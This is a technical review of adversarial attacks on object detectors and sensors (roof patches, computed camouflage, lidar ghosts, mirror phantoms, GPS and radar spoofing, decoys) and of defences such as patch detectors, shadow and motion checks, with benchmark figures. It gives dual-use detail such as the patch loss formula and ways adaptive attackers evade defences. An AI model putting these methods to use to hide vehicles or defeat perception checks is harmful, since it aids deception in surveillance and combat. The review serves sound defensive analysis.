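Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures and can compare an image with any written phrase, so an operator could add "whaling ship" to the list of classes without collecting any pictures of one. A whaler is new to a classifier trained on 20 other classes of vessel, but probably not to a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Radar images, thermal images and secret prototypes are much rarer on the web, so the benefit is likely to be smaller for them. Adding the phrase "captured T-72" wouldn't help the model distinguish a captured tank from any other T-72, because both phrases describe the same picture.

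## Detecting adversarial patches and camouflage

A new type of vehicle may confuse a system by chance, but somebody computes an adversarial patch to cause a particular error. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, describe the procedure for a patch on a car roof. The patch starts as random pixels. A program pastes it onto the cars in several hundred aerial photographs, runs an object detector on them, and changes the pixels to reduce

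L = S + 0.01 × N + 2.5 × V

- S is the highest objectness score in the picture, meaning the detector's score for the presence of an object
- N measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can reproduce
- V adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels

A low V makes the pattern smooth, so less of it is lost when it is printed and photographed. The program also randomly varies the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast so that the finished pattern works in more than one picture.

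A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. Most patch defences scan the whole image, so they may find a patch even when the object detector has missed the vehicle under it.

### How defences find a patch

Some defences, such as SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard, learn from examples. SAC marks the pixels in a patch, while Adyolo and NAPGuard draw a box around it. PAD looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and respond differently to image compression. It can then outline them with SAM, a large general-purpose model for separating the parts of an image.

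Other methods rely on properties that patches tend to have. LGS smooths abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Jedi measures the entropy of small windows of the image, which is how unpredictable their pixel values are. If a share p of the pixels in a window has a given shade, that shade adds −p log₂ p to the total. A window with only one shade, such as part of a plain door panel, has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window with eight equally common shades has 3 bits. Zmask detects unusually strong activations in the object detector's network.

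NutNet and DIFFender use generative models, which learn what normal images look like. These models can rebuild an ordinary street scene well but tend to rebuild a patch badly, so regions of the rebuilt image that differ greatly from the original are suspicious.

Most of these defences black out, smooth or replace the region they find, and then run the object detector on the altered image.

### The 2025 benchmark

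*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors. Its dataset has 94 types of patch and 94,000 images, made from two civilian collections of everyday photographs. The objects to protect were people, mostly seen from ground level. The attacker had complete knowledge of the object detector but, in the main tests, did not know the defence.

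The main measure was average precision (AP), which combines missed objects and false detections. A box counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Suppose some pictures show four people, and the detector's boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The share of boxes that are right so far is 100% when the detector finds the first person, 100% at the second and 75% at the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero. The AP is the average of these four percentages, or about 69%.

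The table shows how nine of the defences performed against hiding attacks. The lowest AP is the worst result across all the attacks and detectors.

| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
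| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |

A drone that processes five frames a second has 0.2 seconds for each. Only NutNet, Adyolo and SAC would keep up, and only if the drone's computer were as fast as the one in the tests. PAD would return its result about 150 frames late, which might be acceptable for reviewing recorded footage but not for following a moving lorry.

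The benefit also depended on the object detector. The patches reduced DDETR's AP to 4.6%, and PAD brought it back up to 66.9%. YOLOv7 still had an AP of 65.1% with no defence, and NutNet lowered that slightly, to 63.7%.

The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee against patches of a limited number and size. An enemy has no reason to stay within those limits. In a separate test with one patch per image on the YOLOv3 detector, both reached about 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet and 32% for no defence. ObjectSeeker's computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

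#### Natural-looking patches

Some attacks use a generative model to produce patches that resemble a dog or a cartoon instead of a jumble of colours. Zheng and colleagues found that most defences barely helped against these patches. NAPGuard raised average precision by 43 points against T-SEA, a conventional attack, but by only 8 points against GNAP, a natural-looking one. DIFFender lowered it by 6 points against GNAP.

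These gains are small partly because the attacks were weak. Without any defence, AP was 73% under GNAP and 37% under T-SEA, so a defence had much less damage to repair under GNAP. The defences also rarely found the GNAP patches, which is more worrying for a system that is supposed to raise a flag. The overlap between the region NAPGuard marked and the real patch fell from 77% for T-SEA to 11% for GNAP. For SAC, it fell from 21% to less than 0.1%.

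Earlier work had suggested that defences struggle with natural-looking patches because these have less fine texture. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine texture between natural-looking patches and the other kind, and concluded that the natural-looking ones were too unlike the patches the defences had learned from. Retraining three defences on the new dataset supports this, since it raised their AP by 15 points on average. The gains were uneven on patch designs left out of the retraining. Against one such design, SAC rose from 4% to 71%, but Adyolo only from 18% to 22%.

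#### Printed patches

For the physical test, the team printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision (AP) without a defence rose from about 60% to 85%. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles.

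PAD lost its lead in this test. It could find and remove the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. In a surveillance system, this fault would hide the people the defence was meant to help find.

#### Attackers who know the defence

The team also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the patch with full knowledge of the defence. These attacks got past many of the defences. SAC was easy to beat, while PAD remained fairly robust.

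To compute a patch, an attacker needs gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the result. Some defences seem to have held up because they interfere with these gradients. PAD's use of SAM makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender's random steps make them unstable. Both defences could still fail against an attacker who finds a better way to estimate the gradients.

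Jedi and Zmask should be harder to evade than LGS. They look for high entropy and strong activations respectively, which seem to be part of what makes a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. LGS looks for abrupt pixel changes, which only some patches have, so an attacker can evade it by making the patch smoother. However, Jedi and Zmask were among the weakest defences to begin with.

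A patch can also be effective with little texture. Woo and Lee increased the weight on smoothness for strips placed around a car in digital images. At a weight of 1, the strips reduced the objectness score by 81%. At a weight of 40, they were almost a single colour but still reduced it by 47%, compared with 21% for strips with a random pattern.

### Patches seen from above

The real-footage results that Woo and Lee report come from an experiment by Du and colleagues, who printed patches about 1.2 metres long on paper and put them on the roofs of three cars. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. For parked cars, the table gives the objectness score with the patch as a share of the score without it.

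| Car and light | From 40 m | From 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, sun | 25% | 51% |
| White, sun | 29% | 75% |
| Grey, shade | 26% | – |
| White, shade | 20% | – |
| Blue, shade | – | 21% |

Results from the grey and white cars suggest that the patches weakened with height, as they did with distance in the phone test. But the two locations also differed, and the team computed separate patches for each. Shade strengthened the attack on the white car but made no difference on the grey one. Movement slightly weakened the attack on the grey car, raising the score to 34%.

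Strips on the ground around the car beat roof patches in digital tests but did worse when printed. The strips left 43% of the detector's score in the digital tests and 75% when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb the strips, while a roof patch stays in the same position on the car.

Adversarial patches reduce detection partly because they cover some of the car, whatever their pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56% to 20%, and a computed adversarial pattern cut it to 4–6%.

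Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) examined this effect more carefully in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They printed and scanned 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could produce, then used only those in their patches. They also removed detail too fine for the camera to capture. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide, whatever the print resolution.

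In simulated aerial images, four object detectors missed 3–5% of vehicles carrying a decal with a computed adversarial pattern and 1–5% of those carrying an ordinary decal of the same size. The computed pattern raised the miss rate by at most 2.6 percentage points, whether its palette was generic or came from the printer measurements. Models that label every pixel of an image did worse, and one failed on 77% of vehicles with the computed decal, compared with 17% of those with the ordinary one.

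The decal's success also depended on the viewing angle. Against another of these pixel-labelling models, it succeeded in 42% of 24 views from almost directly overhead, but in 13% of all the views, which ranged up to 70 degrees from vertical. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate patch for each of the 24 images, every patch worked. This isn't a realistic attack, since nobody knows the exact frame in advance, but it shows how much less effective a patch is when it has to work on every vehicle and from every angle.

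The team also photographed die-cast vehicles with scaled-down decals on them, and none of these attacks succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the result doesn't contradict the 12.1% expected from simulation.

These results look much less alarming than those of Du and colleagues, but Du's team computed its patches against the same detector it later tested, using footage of the street and car park where it would use them. Shrestha's team limited the colours and detail of its decal and tested it on new vehicles against four detectors, only one of which the attacker knew. The decal did no better against that one. An army that paints its lorries before knowing which drone will find them is in a position closer to that of Shrestha's team.

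#### Training with few images

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to make an aerial object detector more resistant to patches when only 780 training images from the site are available. After ordinary training, they blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes and put random patches on the cars, so that the network would learn to recognise a car with part of its roof covered. In a last phase, they mixed in the original images, because otherwise the network started to report cars in the background.

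The table gives the detector's average confidence that a real car is present. The usual threshold for reporting one is 0.5.

| | No defence | Ordinary training on site images | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch, attacker doesn't know the defence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch, attacker knows the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a real car | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

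The strongest of several further attacks lowered ARMOR's score to 0.48, just below the threshold. ARMOR was also weak against motion blur. In a test with palm-sized toy cars, its confidence without a patch was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a detector with ordinary training. With a printed patch, ARMOR's confidence fell only to 0.59, while the ordinary detector's fell to 0.23.

PAD did poorly on the same street. In one example it found only one of two patches, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the smooth pattern and a nearby construction site made the other patch look normal. ARMOR itself does not issue an alert, so if it works, the system reports the car but the operator does not learn that somebody tried to hide it.

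High altitude and low resolution blur the details that an attack relies on, but they also leave fewer pixels for a texture check. Since attackers already make patches smooth enough to survive the blur, a patch that still works from high altitude may be one of the harder ones to find.

### Camouflage, nets and unit markings

Dense, colourful patterns on people and vehicles are normal on a battlefield but unusual in the photographs of civilian life on which most patch defences were developed. The experiments closest to battlefield conditions used patterned clothing. AdvCaT is a computed clothing pattern that, according to *AdvTiles* (2026), looks like natural camouflage. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested SAC on people wearing AdvCaT or another computed pattern, AdvTexture. SAC raised AP from 0.2% to 60.8% against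 AdvTexture, but against AdvCaT, AP was 5.9% with or without it.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) found a similar weakness. Clothing with a computed pattern reduced the AP of most defended detectors to below 5.32%, while a random texture did little harm. Ordinary camouflage may therefore do little harm to an object detector, even though it resembles an adversarial pattern. *VFACamou* (2026) aims to make the two look more alike by computing clothing that hides soldiers from drones' object detectors while matching the colours of the surroundings.

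None of these studies measured how often a patch defence flags ordinary military equipment, but the cues these defences use suggest some likely mistakes. Disruptive paint has sharp borders between contrasting colours, which LGS is designed to detect. A camouflage net is full of small irregular shapes, which give it high entropy, as do the leaves and branches of the trees it imitates. A Jedi threshold low enough to flag the net may therefore flag the trees as well. A generative model trained on civilian cars would probably rebuild a camouflaged lorry badly, whether or not it carried a patch. In all three cases, the defence would tend to flag military vehicles more than civilian ones, even in images that had not been manipulated.

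Unit markings could cause even more trouble. Like an adversarial patch, a white letter or bright panel is small, flat and sharp-edged, and looks unlike the surface around it. Armies put bright panels on their vehicles to help friendly pilots recognise them, so a defence that flags such panels would raise many of its false alarms on friendly vehicles.

Adding pictures of camouflage and markings to the training data should reduce these errors. But the more camouflage a defence learns to accept, the more easily an enemy can hide a computed pattern in the same style. The zebra-striped trucks in Ukraine are also a problem because the stripes cover the whole vehicle, leaving no patch with a border to find.

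### Finding a patch and removing it

Zheng's benchmark mainly measures whether the object detector works again after a defence has altered the image. A system that refers suspicious cases to an operator needs a correct signal that a patch is present, and the defences that restore detection best aren't always the best at providing one. NAPGuard was by far the best at locating patches, but attacks had the lowest success rate against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A buyer who wants suspicious images flagged might therefore prefer NAPGuard, provided it doesn't flag too many clean ones. Neither AP nor the accuracy of the marked region would show whether it does.

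Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained simple classifiers to detect whether an everyday photograph contained a patch, using ten patch designs. When tested on the design it had trained on, the best classifier was right about 99% of the time. When trained on one design and tested on the other nine, the best classifier averaged 80% on one collection of photographs and 77% on another. Random image noise lowered accuracy by another five or six points. These figures combine missed patches with false alarms, so they don't show how many clean images an operator would have to check.

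Removing a patch from the image may also fail to restore detection of the vehicle. In Wang's street scene, the object detector still missed the car after PAD had covered its patch. Shrestha and colleagues found that most of the vehicle pixels that one model missed because of their decal lay directly under it, and blacking out the decal doesn't reveal the roof beneath. An operator who sees a rectangle of odd colours in a parking space can guess that a car is under it.

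The two uses also differ in the harm a mistake does. Wrongly flagging a marking wastes a few seconds of somebody's time, but a defence that blacks out the marking and carries on may delete the panel that identifies a friendly vehicle or the red cross on an ambulance, without the operator knowing it was there. A safer design would keep the original image, run the object detector on both versions, and refer the case whenever the results differ. It should also refer any patch it finds when the detector finds no vehicle in either version, since the patch may still be hiding one.

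## Checking inputs against physics and earlier frames

Patch defences look for unusual textures, which ordinary camouflage also has. Other checks ignore texture and compare a reported object with the other evidence. A real lorry blocks the view of the ground behind it, moves like a lorry, and is still there a tenth of a second later. A false echo or a wrong label may not match this pattern. Almost all the experiments on these checks come from self-driving car research.

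The reasoning behind these checks has four premises:

1. Real objects follow a certain rule, such as casting a shadow.
2. A manipulated input breaks the rule.
3. The sensor is accurate enough to distinguish a broken rule from noise.
4. The attacker can't repair the break at a reasonable cost.

If all four hold, a broken rule is good evidence of manipulation.

### Shadows in laser scans

An attacker can spoof a lidar with a device that captures its laser pulses and sends back delayed copies. The copies create points where nothing exists, and an object detector may report them as a "ghost" car. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, detect ghosts by examining the space behind them. Laser pulses can't pass through a solid car, so a real one has a region without points behind it. If the lidar is at height H and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d, this shadow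 has a length of

l = d × h / (H − h)

A car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres from a lidar mounted 2 metres above the ground casts a shadow 24 metres long.

Real objects almost always follow this rule. In 120 scenes recorded on German streets, 597 of 607 objects had shadows. The exceptions included people standing directly in front of a vehicle, because the vehicle's points filled the space where their shadows should have been.

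The shadow check exposes ghost objects only at short range. The lidar keeps only the strongest return from each pulse, so each fake point replaces the real point behind it, which gives the ghost a partial shadow. Between 5 and 10 metres away, a patch of ground 2 metres square returned 859 points on average, far more than the 200 that the best attackers could fake. Between 15 and 20 metres, it returned only 196, few enough for an attacker to replace them all and imitate a complete shadow. The team therefore limits the check to about 10 metres.

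A few stray points fall inside real shadows too. The software gives each point a weight, which is highest close to the object and along the shadow's centre line. If w is the average weight and w₀ the lowest possible one, the anomaly score is

(w − w₀) / (1 − w₀)

The software flags scores above 0.2. It looks only at the lowest 20 centimetres above the ground, to exclude branches and road signs.

To test this, the team inserted ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists into 600 recorded scenes, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. The check detected 94% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, and took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. The boxes around real objects came from human labels, so an object detector's mistakes would probably make these figures worse. The check missed ghosts in places where the ground already returned no points, and it flagged some real objects with something larger close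 behind them. A tightly parked military convoy could cause many such false alarms.

The limit of 10 metres is a serious weakness because attackers may prefer to work beyond it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and found that creating a ghost within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. A more practical attack creates a moving ghost at medium range, and the victim's software then predicts that the ghost will cross its path.

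Shadows can also reveal real objects that the software has missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) presents a method that searches a scan for empty regions and then locates whatever caused them. Unlike a detector that works on crops, it doesn't need the object detector to have drawn a box.

### Objects that don't move like their labels

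A motion check predicts where an object should be from its earlier positions and flags a detection that appears from nowhere or jumps. In preliminary tests on spoofed lidar data, a prototype called 3D-TC2 detected more than 98% of attacks. But real objects also appear suddenly, for instance when a vehicle drives out of a wood. The check is also unlikely to flag a fake object that moves smoothly for long enough, and the attacker may not have to fool every frame. Zhang and colleagues point out that trackers bridge short gaps, so a tracker that can follow a lorry through missed detections will also help to preserve the track of a fake object.

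*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) checks whether an object's motion fits its label. The system, PercepGuard, feeds the position, height and width of the object's box in each frame to a small neural network, which predicts the object's class from this sequence alone. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the object detector's label. For example, an object labeled "person" is probably a car if its box is wide and moves at 50 km/h.

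PercepGuard needs about five frames to make a reliable guess, or 0.17 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. It raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary tracks in real driving videos, so the rule that objects move in ways typical of their class has many exceptions. The false-alarm rate in a simulator was 8%.

The team then added digital patches that made the object detector label cars as people. PercepGuard detected more than 99% of successful attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know could design a patch that also changed the shape of the box from wide to tall. With the largest patch, big enough to cover the back of most cars, detection fell to 86%. The trick works because a car looks almost motionless from another car following it at the same speed, much like a pedestrian seen from a stationary car.

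Knowing the observing car's speed removes the ambiguity, since a pedestrian can't keep up with a car at 50 km/h. The team added this speed and the object's relative speed, then tested the system in the simulator against attackers who knew about it.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99% |
| Camera and lidar | 98% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 73% |

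The speed data may not explain all of the rise from 86% to 99%, because the two figures come from different datasets. The fall when the attacker controls the speed sensor is better evidence that the data matters. In a physical test, with patches shown on a monitor or by a projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

All the digital attacks made the system classify a car as a person, and cars and people move very differently. A patch that makes a tank look like a lorry would be much harder to detect this way because the two move more alike, and motion can't distinguish them when they are parked.

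### Tracked points and overlapping cameras

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, combined checks in space and time to detect spoofed sensor data. A follow-up by Xu, Deng and Zhang (2025), *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, extends the idea from cars to other robots. It works in four steps:

1. Find distinctive points in the camera image, such as corners.
2. Use earlier frames to calculate where these points are in three dimensions.
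3. Use the vehicle's estimate of its own movement to predict where they will appear in the next frame.
4. Measure the average distance between the predicted and the observed points.

A large error across the whole image suggests that somebody has tampered with the vehicle's motion data. If an object's points are where they should be but its box has vanished or its label has changed, the object is probably still there and the software has been misled. In one simulation, the label on the car ahead changed to "bird" while the car's points stayed in place.

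The team ran ten simulations for each attack in each kind of weather. Outside fog, the system detected 99.5% of attacks, within 64 to 82 milliseconds. In fog, neither it nor PercepGuard nor a third defence detected any attacks, because boxes flickered and distinctive points were hard to find. The team doesn't give an overall false-alarm rate but reports false alarms at highway speeds, where fewer points stay in view long enough to be useful.

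The simulated attackers changed the data abruptly mid-drive. In a physical test with a ground robot, the label for a patched stop sign likewise changed to "sports ball" partway through the approach. A patch that works from the first frame would cause no change of label, so this check would miss it.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that compares pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, both with one another and with those taken a twentieth of a second earlier. The network classifies conditions as normal or as one of three attacks: sound waves that disturb the image stabilizer and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, or small pixel changes that create ghost objects. On 4,450 simulated pairs of frames, it detected every attack without a false alarm, taking 0.16 milliseconds per pair.

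That score is less impressive than it looks, because the network had trained on the same three attacks and the attackers knew nothing about it. CyberDet, an older detector without AD²'s modules for comparing cameras and frames, was right 98.1% of the time, so most of the altered pictures probably contained traces visible without such comparisons. When the team tried to flag the attacks simply as unfamiliar inputs, blurred pictures partly stood out, but the other two kinds were mixed in with normal ones. Because the test included only 1,780 normal pairs, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second.

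### Attacks that stay consistent

The assumption that attackers can't keep their changes consistent with physics and earlier frames has held up worst. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts a vehicle's bounding boxes so that a self-driving car mispredicts the vehicle's path. The label is still correct, and the vehicle still appears to move like a vehicle. PercepGuard found an anomaly in only 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

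*FlyTrap* (2025) is closer to military use because it attacks camera systems that follow a target and draws them dangerously close to it. One version also keeps the false track consistent over time. PercepGuard detected 2.8% of these attacks, below the 5% false-alarm rate that Man and colleagues measured on ordinary tracks, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack.

PercepGuard also did less well when another team tested it against the kind of attack it was built to detect. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians and reported an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The rates originally reported for PercepGuard would give an F1 score of about 0.97 in a test with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary tracks.

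Stricter checks make attacks harder. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) examines an object's parts as well as its bounding box, including how a person's pose changes over time. It reports that an attacker who knows about this check needs changes to the image 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers.

Comparing different sensors should also help, since an attacker then has to deceive all of them in the same way, but some attackers can do this. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies and described lidar attacks that place fake points where they match the camera image. They also simulated a coordinated attack on camera and lidar that created a phantom object with high confidence. They found a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree.

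When several vehicles pool what they see, an attacker can also falsify data about areas that the receiving vehicle can't observe and leave the rest intact. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) finds that checks on single frames are not enough to defend against this. It proposes accumulating evidence over many frames and tracking how far each contributor can be trusted. A drone swarm that shares target positions would face the same problem.

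An attacker with access to a vehicle's internal network can also delay one sensor's data. Each stream remains self-consistent, but the camera and lidar data now come from different moments. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a lorry approaching at 20 metres a second appears 2 metres from its true position, and an aircraft at 200 metres a second appears 20 metres away from its true position. Badly synchronized clocks cause the same error by accident. A designer who widens the tolerance to avoid false alarms also lets an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected.

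### From road vehicles to military sensors

Military sensors usually work at much longer ranges than the 10 metres at which Shadow-Catcher is reliable. At 45 to 50 metres, the patch of ground that had returned 859 points returned about 10, too few to show whether a shadow is complete. Raising the sensor also shortens shadows. For a lidar on a drone 100 metres up, a lorry 3 metres high and 100 metres away horizontally casts a shadow only 3.1 metres long.

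False echoes may be easier to catch in imaging radar, because its pictures also contain dark areas where a vehicle blocks the beam. An inserted echo should need a matching dark area. A thermal camera sends out no beam, so it has no such shadows to check, but motion checks can use its bounding boxes like any others.

At long range, though, those boxes are small. If a 5-metre vehicle is 10 pixels long, each pixel covers half a metre. At five frames a second, an error of one pixel between two frames looks like movement at 2.5 metres a second, which is faster than walking pace. Averaging over several frames reduces the error but takes time. PercepGuard's five frames would take a second at that rate, and a drone that turns away sooner would get no result. A submarine that raises its mast to take a single picture has no earlier frame to compare it with.

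PercepGuard also learned from video shot by cameras fixed behind a windscreen, where people appear as tall, thin shapes at the side of the road. From above, a person is a small blob, and a parked lorry's bounding box changes shape as the drone circles. The network would need retraining on aerial tracks, and the system would have to subtract the drone's own movement accurately. On a car, an attacker has to get within a few centimetres of the speed sensor to falsify its readings. A drone that gets its speed from satellite navigation is more exposed, because an enemy can spoof those signals from a distance.

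Receivers can also check navigation signals against physics. GPS World describes a check for ground vehicles that uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The sensors register every small jolt from the road, and the receiver uses their readings to predict the phase of the satellite's radio wave at the antenna. With authentic signals and an open sky, the predicted and measured phases agree to within millimetres. A distant spoofer can't detect each bump, so its signal should not match the prediction. The check presumably works less well when the vehicle is standing still, since there are no bumps to reproduce.

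Civil aircraft receivers have long used a different check, which compares the distances to several satellites to find one that is inconsistent with the others. It can catch a faulty satellite but may miss a spoofer that imitates all the satellites consistently.

Radar allows a similar comparison because it can measure an object's speed both from the change in its distance between measurements and from the Doppler shift, the change in the echo's frequency caused by motion. For an approaching object, the shift equals 2v/λ, where v is the object's speed and λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, an object approaching at 50 metres a second raises the frequency by about 3,300 hertz. A crude jammer that only delays its false echoes can imitate a change in distance but not the matching Doppler shift. More advanced jammers record the radar's pulse and alter its delay and frequency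 together, so this check does not expose them.

### False signals and false objects

Ghost cars and counterfeit echoes are false signals, where the sensor data contains something that isn't in the scene. A decoy is a false object, which is in the scene, and the only error is identifying it as a tank or an armed drone.

A life-size dummy tank passes every check described here. It blocks laser pulses, leaving an empty region behind it, stays in place from frame to frame, and appears consistently in overlapping cameras. The checks will flag it only by mistake, about as often as they flag a real parked tank. Russia's decoy drones likewise pass the Doppler check because they are flying at the speed the radar measures.

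Passing a physical check should therefore raise confidence that something is there without changing the relative odds of a tank and a decoy. Suppose a system gives a detection a 60% chance of being a tank, 20% of being a decoy and 20% of being a false signal. It then applies a check that passes 95% of physical objects and 5% of false signals. If the detection passes, the chance of a false signal falls to about 1%, while the chance of a tank rises to about 74% and the chance of a decoy to about 25%. A system that treats the pass as confirmation of a tank will be overconfident.

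An adversarial patch on a real vehicle falls between the two categories, because the system mislabels a vehicle that is really there. Motion can expose the false label only if the vehicle's true class moves differently from the class the system assigned.

Mirrors are another borderline case, because the lidar receives only its own pulses, not faked ones, but reports an obstacle where none exists. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors costing about $60 to create these phantom obstacles. If a mirror 10 metres away deflects a pulse onto a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar places the wall 14 metres away, straight ahead and behind the mirror. In trials with a real vehicle, such phantoms could trigger emergency braking. A shadow check might miss the phantom, because the mirror stops pulses from reaching the ground behind it, leaving that region empty as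 a real object would.

To tell a decoy from a tank, a system has to measure something the decoy builder didn't copy. A tank that has just moved has a hot engine and leaves deep tracks in soft ground, whereas a light dummy needs a heater and somebody to fake the tracks to look the same. A lack of heat and tracks is often weak evidence of a decoy, though, because a real tank parked overnight on a hard road is also cold and has left no tracks.

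## Attacks that avoid a flag or force one

A decoy fools a system by copying what its sensors measure. An attacker who knows something about the software can instead try to change the score that determines whether the system raises a flag. If the score moves to the ordinary side of the threshold, a manipulated or novel object passes unflagged. The attacker can also push an ordinary object's score to the suspicious side, so that the system flags it and holds back (forced abstention).

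In nearly all the experiments, the attacker edits the pixels of civilian photographs directly. Researchers limit how much the attacker may change each pixel's brightness, which digital images usually record on a scale from 0 to 255. A change of one step on this scale is practically invisible, and a change of eight leaves the picture's content just as clear to a person.

### Ten early detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that other researchers had recently proposed for catching slightly altered images. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know a detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but had to train a copy on different data.

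Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. Attackers with full knowledge beat all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the detectors, a network that had learned "adversarial" as an extra class, caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it could catch 70% of altered images only by also flagging 40% of ordinary ones, even though the attacker didn't know about it.

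Each attack was a search for a small change that would produce a wrong label without raising a flag. Success depended heavily on how the attacker expressed these two conditions mathematically. The most obvious way often failed, which made a weak detector look strong. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a detector is safe. The adaptive attacks that later beat many patch defences support the same conclusion.

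### Robust detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if a detector withstands changes to an image of up to a certain size, it is possible to build a classifier from it that withstands changes of half that size. Researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly.

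Suppose a system classifies an ordinary picture of a lorry correctly. If somebody alters the picture by up to eight steps, the system either still answers "lorry" or raises a flag. The new classifier receives a picture that somebody may have altered by up to four steps, and works as follows:

1. Run the original system. If it raises no flag, use its answer.
2. If it raises a flag, search all the pictures within four steps of this one for a picture that it doesn't flag, and use its answer for that picture.

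The search always finds an unflagged picture, because the unaltered picture is unflagged and lies within four steps of the altered one. The picture it finds is at most eight steps from the unaltered picture. Within that distance, the system flags every picture it gets wrong, so its answer for the unflagged picture must be "lorry".

Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of four steps can be turned into a detector that withstands eight. The detector flags a picture if the classifier labels any picture within four steps of it differently. This means it also flags unaltered pictures on which an attacker could have misled the classifier.

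The search is impractical because there are far too many possible pictures within four steps to check. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a practical detector is easier to build than a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely to help much, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of training data than of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. That argument is a judgement about current methods, not part of the proof.

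The result is most useful for checking published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. For example, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector appeared to keep a CIFAR-10 system safe on 81% of images against changes of 20 steps. That implies a classifier that is right on 81% of images after changes of ten steps, when the best known classifier managed 59%. Another detector, tested on handwritten digits, seemed to withstand changes larger than the typical distance between a picture of one digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace a 3 with an 8.

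The claims for these detectors were more likely too strong than evidence of an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, because most of the papers had tested only a few fixed attacks. Tramèr treated their results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack, which may be a harsher reading than some of the designers intended. Later attacks broke many of the detectors completely.

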